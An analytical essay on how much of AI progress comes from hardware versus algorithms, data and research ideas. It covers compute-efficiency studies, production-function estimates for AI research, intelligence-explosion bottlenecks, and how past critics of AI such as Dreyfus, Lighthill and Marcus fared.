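In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, programmers compete to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Because the hardware is fixed, the drop in training time from 45 minutes in 2024 to under 3 minutes in 2025 came entirely from software. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, has analysed 77 of the contest's records. The third came from Muon, a new rule for adjusting a network's numbers, which a summary of METR's findings on the website 4o4-ai calls a breakthrough. Other deep ideas arrived much later, one of them at record 58.

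The list of records leaves out ideas that failed, so it can't show how much work each success took. The model is also tiny by current standards, with 124 million adjustable numbers, so some of the record-setting tricks may be useless in a large model, and the list would miss ideas that help only large models.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, separated the effects of training recipes and training text, which earlier studies had grouped together as methods. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published recipe for building a language model and a public collection of training text. They then trained models on different combinations, such as a 2019 recipe with 2025 text and the reverse. They compared the models on ten fairly easy sets of questions rather than on accuracy at predicting text, because that accuracy depends on which text a model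 was trained on.

With 10^19 FLOP of training, the newer text improved efficiency 12-fold and the newer recipes 3.7-fold. If these gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, with data contributing roughly two-thirds on a logarithmic scale. The better text came from wider collection and from new ways of extracting and filtering it. Some of that took cleverness, but it fits Hanson's 1998 complaint that many AI problems were short of knowledge better than it fits what McCarthy meant by understanding how to program intelligence.

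Patel and Han's runs were about 30,000 times smaller than GPT-3's. Leading language models already used transformers by 2019, so the experiment also leaves out the design change that Gundlach and colleagues found mattered most. The 3.7-fold figure may therefore be far below the gains that better designs have produced in the largest models.

### OpenAI's loss figures

Companies seldom publish the measurements that outsiders would need to repeat this work on leading models, but OpenAI released some in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that most AI methods only harness intelligence that comes from a simpler process, training a system to predict a very large body of data. He wanted developers to track progress by how well their models predict.

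The measure is called *log-perplexity*, or *pretraining loss*. Language models handle text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate the loss. After the model reads "I really like", it gives some probability to the token that actually comes next, such as "chocolate". The mean of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities, taken over every token, is the loss. A lower loss means the model predicts the text better.

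OpenAI scored models on a fixed sample of its own code, kept out of training. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), on the news site overfeed.news, lists the main figures. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, which means that it typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37%. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, or 40%. A model that scored about 0.76, or 47%, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

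In the METR analysis *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the loss of OpenAI's 13 models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, then by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. The Swedish news site Techkoll reported in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) that METR later gave a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

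Steady growth in compute would not normally cause such a bend. With unchanged methods, each tenfold increase in compute usually lowers the loss by a little less than the one before, so the line should flatten. Either the compute in each training run jumped in 2026, or methods and data improved suddenly, or something had been going wrong before. The published figures don't show which, because they give dates but not training compute. Raschka wrote that he would love to see the same chart plotted against FLOP. That would show how much of the fall came from scale.

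*gw's Shortform* (2026) offered a dull explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Then a model code-named Spud arrived in about March 2026, which one of OpenAI's founders described as two years of research coming together. By then the company also had far more compute than it had managed to use for pretraining before, so it could scale up several times in quick succession. gw did not claim to know this was true, but thought other explanations should have to improve on it.

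If gw is right, OpenAI had plenty of computers in 2024 and 2025 but lacked working methods. It would then have been wrong to blame its lack of progress in pretraining on slow computers, or to conclude that pretraining had reached its limit. Once the methods worked, the unused compute produced gains within months, so it would be hard to say whether the methods or the compute caused the improvement.

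Part of the bend could also come from how OpenAI measured. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so a model can improve without appearing to. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the graph was an artefact, and the sample of code was small. The blog's author doubted that this explained the whole pattern.

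Anthropic's figures give some independent support. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in December. Techkoll reports METR's view that this loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's, because it had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies used different test data, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

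### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Pretraining loss doesn't measure the effect of what developers do to a model afterwards. The main addition is *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and an algorithm strengthens the behavior that tended to earn good scores. Since 2024, developers have used it to produce *reasoning models*, which write out long reasoning before they answer.

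These steps can matter as much as pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o with o3, a later reasoning model from OpenAI. The two had about the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a measure of general capability and o3 scored 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Don't Worry About the Vase likewise reports that pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, yet OpenAI's models became far more capable.

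Some of this gain may come from more compute rather than better methods, because models with equal pretraining loss can use different amounts of compute. Reinforcement learning makes a model produce a huge number of attempts, and a reasoning model may generate thousands of tokens to answer one question. To separate the effect of methods from that of machines, an experiment would have to hold that compute fixed too.

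Epoch AI ran into this problem when it looked for an acceleration in AI capabilities. Three of its four measures sped up around the time reasoning models appeared. The fourth, based on a set of programming tasks called WeirdML, did not. Developers also began using more reinforcement learning and more compute per answer within the same few months, so Epoch could not tell which change was responsible for the acceleration. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggested that recent training had not focused on working under such limits.

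*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 2026) estimates the gains made outside pretraining. It covers 19 reasoning models whose developers had published their *weights*, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Ivanov measured each underlying model's pretraining loss on fresh text and code, corrected for differences in how the models split text into tokens, and fitted a formula that predicted a model's score on Epoch's capability index from its loss and release date.

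Among models with the same loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of that improvement happened without better pretraining, with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75%. The result hardly changed when Ivanov measured loss on ordinary web text instead of code, which weakens one objection to OpenAI's graph, that recent models simply train on more code. But the models span only eighteen months, and Ivanov was unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' private models. Release date also reflects everything else that changed over time, including how much compute developers used for reinforcement learning and for each answer.

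The blogger nostalgebraist, writing in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024 onwards), noticed that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, and that Anthropic's made the same one-time shift in late 2025. Some people explained Anthropic's acceleration by the help its programmers were getting from AI, but nostalgebraist suggested it might be the same jump from reinforcement learning, a year later. If so, adopting one method about doubled each company's pace of improvement. But the method needed large-scale training to work, so this doesn't show that it would have helped much on small machines.

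OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster in 2026, but neither Epoch's index nor METR's own shows a matching acceleration. Techkoll describes a possible explanation from METR researchers, which METR presents only as a hypothesis. Models also differ in how well they use many output tokens, and gains in that skill may have raised scores in the years when loss barely moved. Falling loss may then have become the main source of improvement, while the overall pace stayed roughly the same. Kaplan also found that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly increased capability with almost no change in loss.

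### When the old method could not do the task

Measuring an efficiency gain requires a target that both the old and the new method can reach. Hernandez and Brown could measure progress after AlexNet because every later network they compared could match AlexNet's accuracy. Their figure does not include AlexNet's own gain over earlier methods. None of the hand-designed programs in the 2012 contest came close to its accuracy, and nobody knows how much compute they would have needed to match it, or whether any amount would have been enough. If no amount would have been enough, the efficiency gain is infinite, and a logarithmic split between machines and methods attributes all the progress to methods.

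Researchers can try to fill the gap by extending the old method's curve, as Gundlach and colleagues did for LSTMs. This works only if the old method would have kept improving at the same rate. That assumption is risky because the chess program Fritz, given enough compute, can match a much later program's 1995-level play but not its full strength.

The studies miss part of the value of hardware for the same reason. The transformer would have been of little use on a PDP-10, whose main memory was far too small to hold even the NanoGPT model. Nobody can say by what factor the transformer would have improved that machine's programs, because none of them could have used it for anything like GPT-3's tasks.

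For most of AI's history, no known method could reach human-level AGI. Grace's estimate covers only tasks that programs could already do, at least poorly, so it would not have applied to common sense in 1976.

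## Whether new ideas themselves depend on computing power

AI researchers test their ideas on computers. If faster machines help them find better ideas, a shortage of ideas may partly be a shortage of computing power. Moravec and McCarthy both wrote as if ideas and computing power were independent, so that AI could be short of one and have plenty of the other.

Hanson raised a related question in 1998, when he asked Moravec whether progress depended on the speed of the typical researcher's computer. If so, he wrote, AI could advance much faster if a few researchers were given supercomputers and the rest were fired. Moravec answered that moving all the equipment to 1% of the laboratories would have gained about seven years, but that the political fallout would probably have cut funding by 90%. Hanson pointed out that by Moravec's logic the plan still worked, because even after the cut each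 remaining researcher would have ten times as much computing power as before.

### Moravec's staffing model

Moravec then worked out his toy model, which trades researchers for faster machines. A researcher and a workstation with support each cost $100,000 a year. The workstation has 100 MIPS in year 1. Full AI needs 10^8 MIPS, a million times as much, and the price of computing halves every year. Since a million is about 2^20, a $100,000 machine reaches the required speed after about twenty years. A machine that costs a hundred times as much reaches it between six and seven years sooner.

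| Researchers | Machine cost per researcher | Salaries | All machines | Total per year | Full AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100,000 | $100 million | $100 million | $200 million | year 20 |
| 500 | $200,000 | $50 million | $100 million | $150 million | year 19 |
| 125 | $800,000 | $12.5 million | $100 million | $112.5 million | year 17 |
| 10 | $10 million | $1 million | $100 million | $101 million | year 14 |

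Moravec wrote that the money saved by firing people would pay for the extra computing power. But in his figures, the remaining researchers only get the computers of those who were fired, and the saved salaries go unspent. With ten researchers, about half of the original $200 million is left over. Spending it on computers would double the power of their machines and bring full AI forward by another year.

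A more serious problem is that the calculated date depends only on the machines. Researchers count only as a cost, so a single researcher with the whole machine budget would finish in about year 10. Moravec knew this left something out, which is why he doubted that ten people could make enough discoveries. He also noted that supercomputers were less reliable than standard machines and came with less software, which would have given the ten extra work.

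Hanson called the model a start, but said it needed a *production function*, which here would be a formula giving the rate of successful trials for any combination of researchers and MIPS. He said that if extra researchers never got in one another's way, the best plan under this formula would be to wait for cheap hardware, a plan he took up again in 2000.

### A production function for research

Economists often use a formula with a *constant elasticity of substitution*. Let K be the compute available for research and L the research labour, both set to 1 at today's level. If they matter equally at the start, then

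speed of research = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is above 1, a laboratory with few computers can compensate with more researchers. When it is below 1, the scarcer input limits output, just as ten people sharing one shovel dig little faster than one person. When it is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of the product of K and L.

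The table shows how many times as fast research would go if labour increased and compute stayed the same:

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (easy substitution) | 4.3 | 266 | no limit |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 (poor substitution) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

With ten times the labour, the fastest and slowest cases differ by a factor of less than two and a half. A laboratory that has grown only tenfold would therefore struggle to tell which case it is in, even though the cases later lead to completely different outcomes.

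Because the two inputs have equal weight, the same figures apply if compute grows and labour stays fixed. If compute is a poor substitute for labour, a thousand times the compute would only double how fast the same researchers make progress. Poor substitution therefore weakens the case that either machines or ideas alone would be enough.

The formula also gives a different result for Moravec's ten researchers, who have the same total compute as the original thousand but 1% of the people. At an elasticity of 2, their research would start at about 30% of the original speed, and at 0.5 it would start at 2%. Moravec's gain came entirely from concentrating the compute in a few large machines. The formula counts only total compute, so it doesn't account for whether any one machine is big enough for the program that researchers want to test. Machine size matters a great deal when people try to measure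 the elasticity.

### Estimates from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The data had 27 observations between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Over that time compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. The more companies respond to such a change by buying more compute per researcher, the better the two inputs substitute for each other.

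The simple version of the calculation gave an elasticity of 2.58, which means that researchers and compute can easily substitute for each other. Whitfill and Wu then replaced compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest training runs, because they reasoned that as the leading models grow, researchers need bigger experiments to learn anything useful about them. This version gave −0.10. The formula doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

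The two results disagree because one uses the price of a FLOP and the other uses the price of a large experiment. If the cost of a FLOP falls tenfold while the largest training runs become a hundred times as big, a full-size experiment costs ten times as much. In the real data, companies spent a shrinking share of their money on wages and a growing share on compute. If compute is measured in FLOPs, they were shifting their spending towards something that was getting cheaper, which suggests that compute can substitute for labour. If it is measured in large experiments, they were spending a growing share on something whose price was rising faster than wages, which suggests that they couldn't do without it.

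The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they applied one ratio to every company and year. It came from a news report that OpenAI spent $1 on research compute for every $3 on training in 2024. The method relies on changes over time, so a wrong ratio would not affect the estimates if the true ratio was constant, but both could be wrong if it changed. The estimate based on large experiments is at greater risk, because using a fixed ratio amounts to assuming that the number of such experiments never changed.

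The simple estimate also depends on how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used another method, it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which implies poor rather than easy substitution. A year later, they and seven other economists and researchers described the findings as inconclusive in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

### How much compute goes into experiments

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) gives better evidence of how companies use their research compute. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, but only about $500 million of that went into the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data, unreleased models and other research.

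Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took about 23% of MiniMax's research compute spending and 12% of Z.ai's. These estimates have wide margins of error. Experiments also leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so they probably account for a smaller share of the calculations than of the spending.

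Even so, all three companies spent several times as much on finding out what to train as on the final training. This is strong evidence that AI companies use computers to come up with many of their ideas, or at least to find out which ones are good. It doesn't show how many experiments they needed, since a company with plenty of chips may try ten designs when more careful thought would have ruled out eight.

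Once a company has found a good method, others can learn from it without repeating all the experiments. Denain and Wu therefore expected companies behind the leaders to put a larger share of their compute into final runs. MiniMax fits that expectation, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to confirm it.

More recent totals don't separate out spending on experiments. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, but this figure also covers final training runs and serving customers. Epoch AI attributes $4.1 billion of Anthropic's roughly $9.7 billion in 2025 expenses to training models.

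### Unlimited researchers on the same machines

The elasticity matters more now that AI programs have begun to help with AI research. Some people expect a *software intelligence explosion*, in which programs find better algorithms, those algorithms produce more capable programs, and progress keeps getting faster without new hardware. This would strongly support the view that better thinking can make up for weak machines.

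An elasticity below 1 makes such an explosion unlikely, because the fixed supply of compute caps the speed of research. Whitfill and Wu showed that progress could then keep accelerating only if each improvement made the next one sufficiently easier to find. In that case human researchers could produce an explosion without AI's help, which Whitfill and Wu thought fairly implausible.

In a 2024 paper for Epoch AI, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho tried to measure how quickly ideas get harder to find. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, also from Epoch AI, summarises their results as a *return to research*. At a return of 1, doubling research effort eventually doubles software efficiency. If AI does all the research and compute for experiments is no obstacle, progress accelerates at any return above 1. The estimate for the chess program Stockfish, which had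 the best data, was 0.83, but the range of uncertainty included 1. The middle estimates for four other fields were above 1, but the data for them were much more limited.

In the Stockfish study, "effort" meant the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes, so it already combined programmers' ideas with the computer time needed to check them. Epoch AI also noted that hardware and software had improved at similar rates, possibly because better hardware lets researchers explore more complex algorithms. If so, software progress might slow once hardware stopped improving, even with far more researchers.

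A later post from Epoch AI applied an elasticity of 0.7, estimated for American manufacturing, and concluded that an explosion would end before efficiency had risen tenfold. Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He calculated that this elasticity would limit AI research to about six times its current speed, even with trillions of superintelligent researchers. He found that hard to believe because such researchers could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and learn the same things from smaller ones, which has no obvious equivalent in manufacturing.

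Davidson also questioned how far the manufacturing figures apply to an intelligence explosion. Economists usually see the ratio of workers to machines change by about a factor of two, whereas an explosion would change it by many factors of ten. They also study the effect of more workers, not of workers who are much cleverer or think much faster. Over longer periods, they tend to find that workers and machines can replace each other more easily, perhaps because firms reorganise to use whatever they have most of. Davidson thought fast AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks.

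Davidson's best argument is that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a new method halves the compute a network needs, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on the same chips. He also answers the objection that only very large experiments matter and that the largest training runs would grow too. He pointed out that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute for a decade, so researchers could run fewer and fewer experiments close to the size of the largest runs. If those experiments were the main constraint, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it did not.

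That reply is good but not conclusive. Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the measured gain from algorithms came from designs whose advantage grows with scale, so larger training runs may have kept measured progress high even as full-size experiments became rarer.

Davidson mentions the extreme case of an infinite number of researchers, who wouldn't need compute because they could do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads. But even if all eight billion people on Earth each did one operation every ten seconds, training GPT-3 would still take about 12 million years.

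Davidson thought an elasticity between 0.83 and 1 most likely. In that range, limits on compute would have little effect early in an explosion, but could stop it after research labour had grown about 100,000-fold. He put the chance of a 100,000-fold rise in effective compute within a year, on existing hardware, at 10% to 40%. More recent work has not removed the uncertainty. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) says that a shortage of compute for experiments could hold AI back, but does not model this.

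*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests a direct test in which companies would give their teams random amounts of staff and compute and compare the results. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. Hanson asked in 1998 for this production function, which relates research progress to staff and compute, and nobody has yet measured it well.

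### The complexity brake

Understanding might also advance at its own pace, however much computing power is available. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued this in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, a 2011 essay in *MIT Technology Review* responding to Kurzweil's prediction that machine intelligence would transform civilisation by about 2045. They said faster hardware would not be enough, because building the software would first require a detailed scientific understanding of human thought. They expected that understanding to come slowly because of a "complexity brake", meaning that the more scientists learn about a system like the brain, the more specialised knowledge and complicated theories they need to make further progress.

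Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that month. He argued that the human genome compresses to about 50 million bytes, far too few to describe each of the brain's trillions of connections separately, so much of the brain must repeat simpler patterns. He also quoted an example of rapid progress in software, in which the time needed to solve a standard planning problem fell by a factor of about 43 million between 1988 and 2003. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms about 43,000.

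The genome's small size is a weak answer to Allen and Greaves, because a short set of instructions can take a very long time to find, and this one took evolution hundreds of millions of years. Progress on the planning problem is better evidence that ideas can advance quickly, but that problem had an exact definition and a clear measure of success, which nobody had for common sense.

Later events did more to weaken their argument. GPT-3 learned to answer most of the common-sense questions it was tested on, although its designers had no detailed theory of how people answer them. The complexity brake may still describe neuroscience well, but researchers built capable systems without a complete understanding of the brain.

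AI research does seem to face a milder form of diminishing returns. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses estimates that algorithmic efficiency in language models has roughly tripled each year, while the research effort behind it has also roughly tripled. Steady progress has therefore required rapidly growing effort. The ratio of efficiency growth to effort growth is about 1, which is still a much better return than the 0.25 to 0.32 that Epoch AI's summary estimates for the American economy as a whole.

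### Ideas that wait for cheaper machines

By 2014, Hanson had moved closer to Moravec's view. He wrote that most software innovation seemed to follow from better hardware rather than from programmers' creativity. In his view, good ideas are usually available already but can't be used until the hardware they need is cheap enough. He based this partly on his nine years as an AI researcher, during which he never saw the choice between reasonable overall designs make a huge difference.

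In the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Shulman described several ways new ideas can depend on computing power. More compute lets researchers run more experiments and refine the formulas that chess programs use to judge positions. It also makes researchers more interested in algorithms that work best on large machines. He noted that compute for AI had grown by many factors of ten, while the human labour devoted to it had grown by only a few.

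Vanessa Kosoy objected that Shulman's comparison understates what people contribute. Even if the number of researchers stays the same, they produce new algorithms every year that add to the existing ones, so knowledge can grow steadily. Her objection is sound, and people may have contributed more than the comparison suggests.

The history of neural networks supports Hanson up to a point. Convolutional networks existed in 1989, but researchers lacked fast enough chips and enough labelled photographs for them until 2012. Still, calling the idea "available" in 1989 is a little misleading, because it was one of many proposals and researchers needed powerful machines to discover that it would work well on a large scale.

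Some ideas can be evaluated without running them on a computer. Anyone can work out with pencil and paper that repeatedly halving an alphabetical list finds an entry faster than reading from the top. Researchers depend on compute most when they can't predict a method's performance by reasoning about it, as with large neural networks.

If research has to wait for hardware, it is still too early to judge a method when the first adequate machine arrives. The writer gwern made this argument in the same comments, noting that the deep learning boom did not start as soon as chips became cheap enough, because researchers still needed time to try things. A critic who accepts that compute was once too scarce should therefore allow some years of work on adequate machines before treating failure as strong evidence.

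Computers are starting to do some of the work of researchers. Whitfill and Wu cite AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system built on a language model, which found algorithms that cut the training time of language models by 1%. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at no more than 1%, but some of the company's chips now do work that its programmers used to do.

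Moravec hoped in 1976 that improved programs would help people write better ones. So far the effect seems too weak to keep progress accelerating without more staff or hardware. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index would have to raise research productivity by about 15% to sustain that acceleration. Even if Anthropic's engineers were right that Claude made them four times as productive, which the economists doubt, the gain since early 2025 would be only about 9% per point.

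## How past verdicts on AI turned out

If weak machines make criticism unreliable, the people who dismissed AI in the 1960s and 1970s should have a poor record. We can test this better by checking whether the methods they attacked began to work once faster machines arrived than by counting their correct predictions. If a critic had predicted in 1965 that AI would achieve little in the next twenty years, that would have come true if the field's ideas were bad, but also if the ideas were good and the computers were too slow.

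### Dreyfus on rules and common sense

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote the best-known early attack on AI, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), for the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. It began with predictions made in 1957 by Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders. Simon expected that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new mathematical theorem and write music that critics admired.

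With two years to go, Dreyfus saw little sign of this. A chess program that Simon had helped write had lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 35 moves. American government agencies had spent about $16 million on computer translation and still had no good translations. In each part of the field, Dreyfus found early success followed by unexpected difficulty.

Dreyfus thought AI's difficulty came from the way programs handle facts. Someone betting on a horse usually considers its age, jockey and past races, but the result may depend on whether the horse is allergic to goldenrod. A program would never finish checking every such fact, but if it ignored them all, it would sometimes miss the one that mattered. People somehow notice what is relevant without going through a list. Dreyfus concluded that digital computers could handle simple formal problems, could do only a little with chess and Go, and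 could not understand ordinary language. He thought progress on language would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort".

Dreyfus's doubts about the near future were justified. Simon's predictions about chess and mathematics came true about thirty years late, with Deep Blue and the theorem prover EQP. But better programming was enough to make Dreyfus's account of computer chess out of date by 1967, when he lost a game to Mac Hack, a program running on a computer of that time. He protested that he had only described the programs that existed in 1965.

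In *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1972) called further significant progress in AI "extremely unlikely" and argued that AI could never fully succeed, because human needs and bodies determine which facts matter to us. A table in the book lists activities for which he thought no kind of program would work, including translating natural language and recognising distorted patterns, both of which ordinary digital computers now do.

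But Dreyfus wrote that he was attacking the attempt to program a fully formed adult intelligence. He left open whether a computer could start like a child and learn, which was beyond the techniques of the day, though he doubted it could. Language models succeeded by learning. They begin training with nothing like a dictionary, and nobody gives them one later (book excerpt in Fortune, 2026). Dreyfus was right that people would not manage to write down the rules of language and common sense, but he did not foresee that a digital computer could find a substitute for those rules in examples.

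New ideas and better hardware overturned his verdict on language. Storing GPT-3's 175 billion adjustable numbers at two bytes each takes about 300,000 times the main memory of a PDP-10. But faster machines did much less for the method he had attacked, as Cyc showed.

How accurate Dreyfus was therefore depends on what he was claiming. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed past AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, judged his 1965 criticisms of the methods of the time "largely correct, for roughly the right reasons". He noted that Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one programmed with those methods. That is a fair reading of much of the paper, but it doesn't justify the remark about an entirely different sort of computer.

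Dreyfus had taken that idea partly from Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. In 1961 Shannon suggested that translation and pattern recognition might need a machine whose components perform a function together without each having a simple job of its own. Neural networks fit that description well, and they turned out to run well as programs on digital chips.

In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, identified the main weakness in Dreyfus's case against AI. He complained that Dreyfus treated his own inability to imagine an algorithm as a reason to believe that none existed.

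### Minsky and Papert on perceptrons

A year later, Papert and his colleague Marvin Minsky published a different kind of criticism in *Perceptrons*, a book about a simple type of neural network with one layer of weights. A perceptron multiplies each input by its weight, adds up the results and outputs yes if the total exceeds a threshold.

Such a network cannot do some tasks. Suppose it has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer yes when exactly one is 1. Call the weights *v* and *w* and the threshold *t*.

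1. When both inputs are 0, the total is 0. The answer should be no, so *t* can't be less than 0.
2. When only one input is 1, the answer should be yes, so *v* and *w* must each be greater than *t*.
3. When both inputs are 1, the total is *v* + *w*, which is greater than 2*t* and therefore greater than *t*. The perceptron answers yes, but it should answer no.

Minsky and Papert proved general limits on what perceptrons can compute. For example, a perceptron can't tell whether a picture has an odd or even number of black dots unless at least one of its detectors looks at the whole picture. No choice of weights gets around this, so a faster computer would not help.

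These proofs from 1969 still hold. Minsky and Papert wrongly suspected that research on networks with more layers would also be unproductive, though they called this an intuition and said that people should investigate it. One extra layer solves the two-input problem. One unit turns on when at least one input is 1, another turns on when both are, and the output unit turns on only when the first is on and the second is off.

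Researchers had no good way to train such networks until the 1980s. With the new method, a network with nine adjustable numbers could typically learn this task in a few thousand passes through its four examples. At roughly a hundred operations per example, that is a few million operations, which a PDP-10 could have done in well under a minute. The new method was therefore enough to refute the suspicion in principle. But neural networks became the best way to recognise photographs only when AlexNet combined that method with far more computing power and data.

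A textbook that Muehlhauser cites reports that funding for neural networks fell to almost nothing soon after *Perceptrons* appeared. The networks also had strong competition. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart later described two rival schools. One used logic and took problem solving as its model of intelligence, while the other used statistics and focused on learning. The logical school had most of the early successes. If *Perceptrons* did discourage people from studying networks with more layers, it delayed the research that would have disproved Minsky and Papert's suspicion.

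### The reports that cut funding

In 1966 an American advisory committee wrote that nobody had produced a machine translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect". It was right, and it had carefully limited its claim to the near future. The government cancelled its funding for machine translation, but a lack of immediate prospects is a weak reason to stop research that might improve them.

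James Lighthill's British survey of 1973 was broader. He approved of automation for particular jobs and of computer models of the brain, but was much less impressed by the work meant to connect the two, especially the attempt to build general-purpose robots. His main technical reason was the combinatorial explosion. The government then ended its support for AI research at all but two universities.

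Within a decade, AI was commercially successful. Expert systems, which apply rules collected from specialists, spread through large companies. By 1986, one called R1 was saving Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year by helping to configure computer orders. Britain had also restored much of its AI funding by then.

Expert systems are evidence for both sides of the argument about hardware. According to a 1984 magazine article that Muehlhauser quotes, Minsky and another AI researcher, Roger Schank, said expert systems mostly used twenty-year-old techniques that cheaper computing had made practical. This supports Moravec, but each system worked only within a narrow subject, so their success did little to answer Lighthill's doubts about general-purpose machines.

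Lighthill was right that programs could not search through every possibility. Later programs such as AlphaGo learned which possibilities to ignore, which took new ideas as well as faster machines. His report is still a good description of what AI had achieved by 1973, but he was wrong to doubt that the parts of the field belonged together. The neural networks behind today's language models began as simplified models of the brain, and companies now use them for automation.

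### Marcus on deep learning

The psychologist Gary Marcus had far less reason to worry that machines were too weak. He has criticised *deep learning*, the training of neural networks with many layers, since soon after AlexNet's victory. In *The New Yorker* in November 2012, he wrote that deep learning was only part of what intelligent machines would need, because it had no obvious way of performing logical inferences and could not represent cause and effect. In his March 2022 *Nautilus* essay, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", he argued that making language models bigger would not make them reliable, and that researchers should combine them with programs that manipulate explicit symbols.

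Marcus criticized one method, deep learning, and thought that AI could succeed by another route. "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" now looks wrong. By 2026 the largest training runs used roughly 700 times as much compute as GPT-3's, and larger models trained with better methods kept improving.

Mathematics is the most striking example because it depends on the logical inference that Marcus said deep learning lacked. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people who foresaw what AI would soon do in mathematics. Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". Todd writes that in September 2026 AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set with a million-dollar prize for each, though formal validation could take several years. By October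 it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

The 2012 article holds up better. Bigger versions of AlexNet would not have proved theorems, and developers had to add the transformer, reinforcement learning and long written reasoning. Many systems also run ordinary computer programs, which gives them some of the mixture Marcus recommended. But the network still selects which program to run, and developers did not have to replace deep learning to build these systems. New ideas and more compute both contributed, and several of the ideas worked only with a lot of compute.

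Bostrom defended AI's prospects by arguing that computers would become fast enough, but he also underestimated backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks, which benefited from that speed. He wrote in 1998 that it worked for up to a few thousand neurons but "doesn't scale well". Fourteen years later, AlexNet used it with about 650,000.

### Forecasts based on hardware

People who reasoned from hardware made two kinds of forecast. One was about when computers would reach a certain speed, and the other was about when AI would reach human level. The first kind is easy to check:

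| Forecast, in operations per second | What happened |
|---|---|
| Moravec, 1976: 10^12 for a million dollars by about 1986 | In 1985 the Cray-2 supercomputer did about 2 × 10^9 and cost more than ten million dollars |
| Moravec, 1988: 10^13 for ten million dollars before 2010 | In 2003 Virginia Tech built a machine of that speed for about five million dollars |
| Bostrom, 1998: 10^14 between 2004 and 2008, and 10^17 between 2015 and 2024, on the best supercomputers | Blue Gene/L passed the first figure by 2005 and Summit the second by 2018 |
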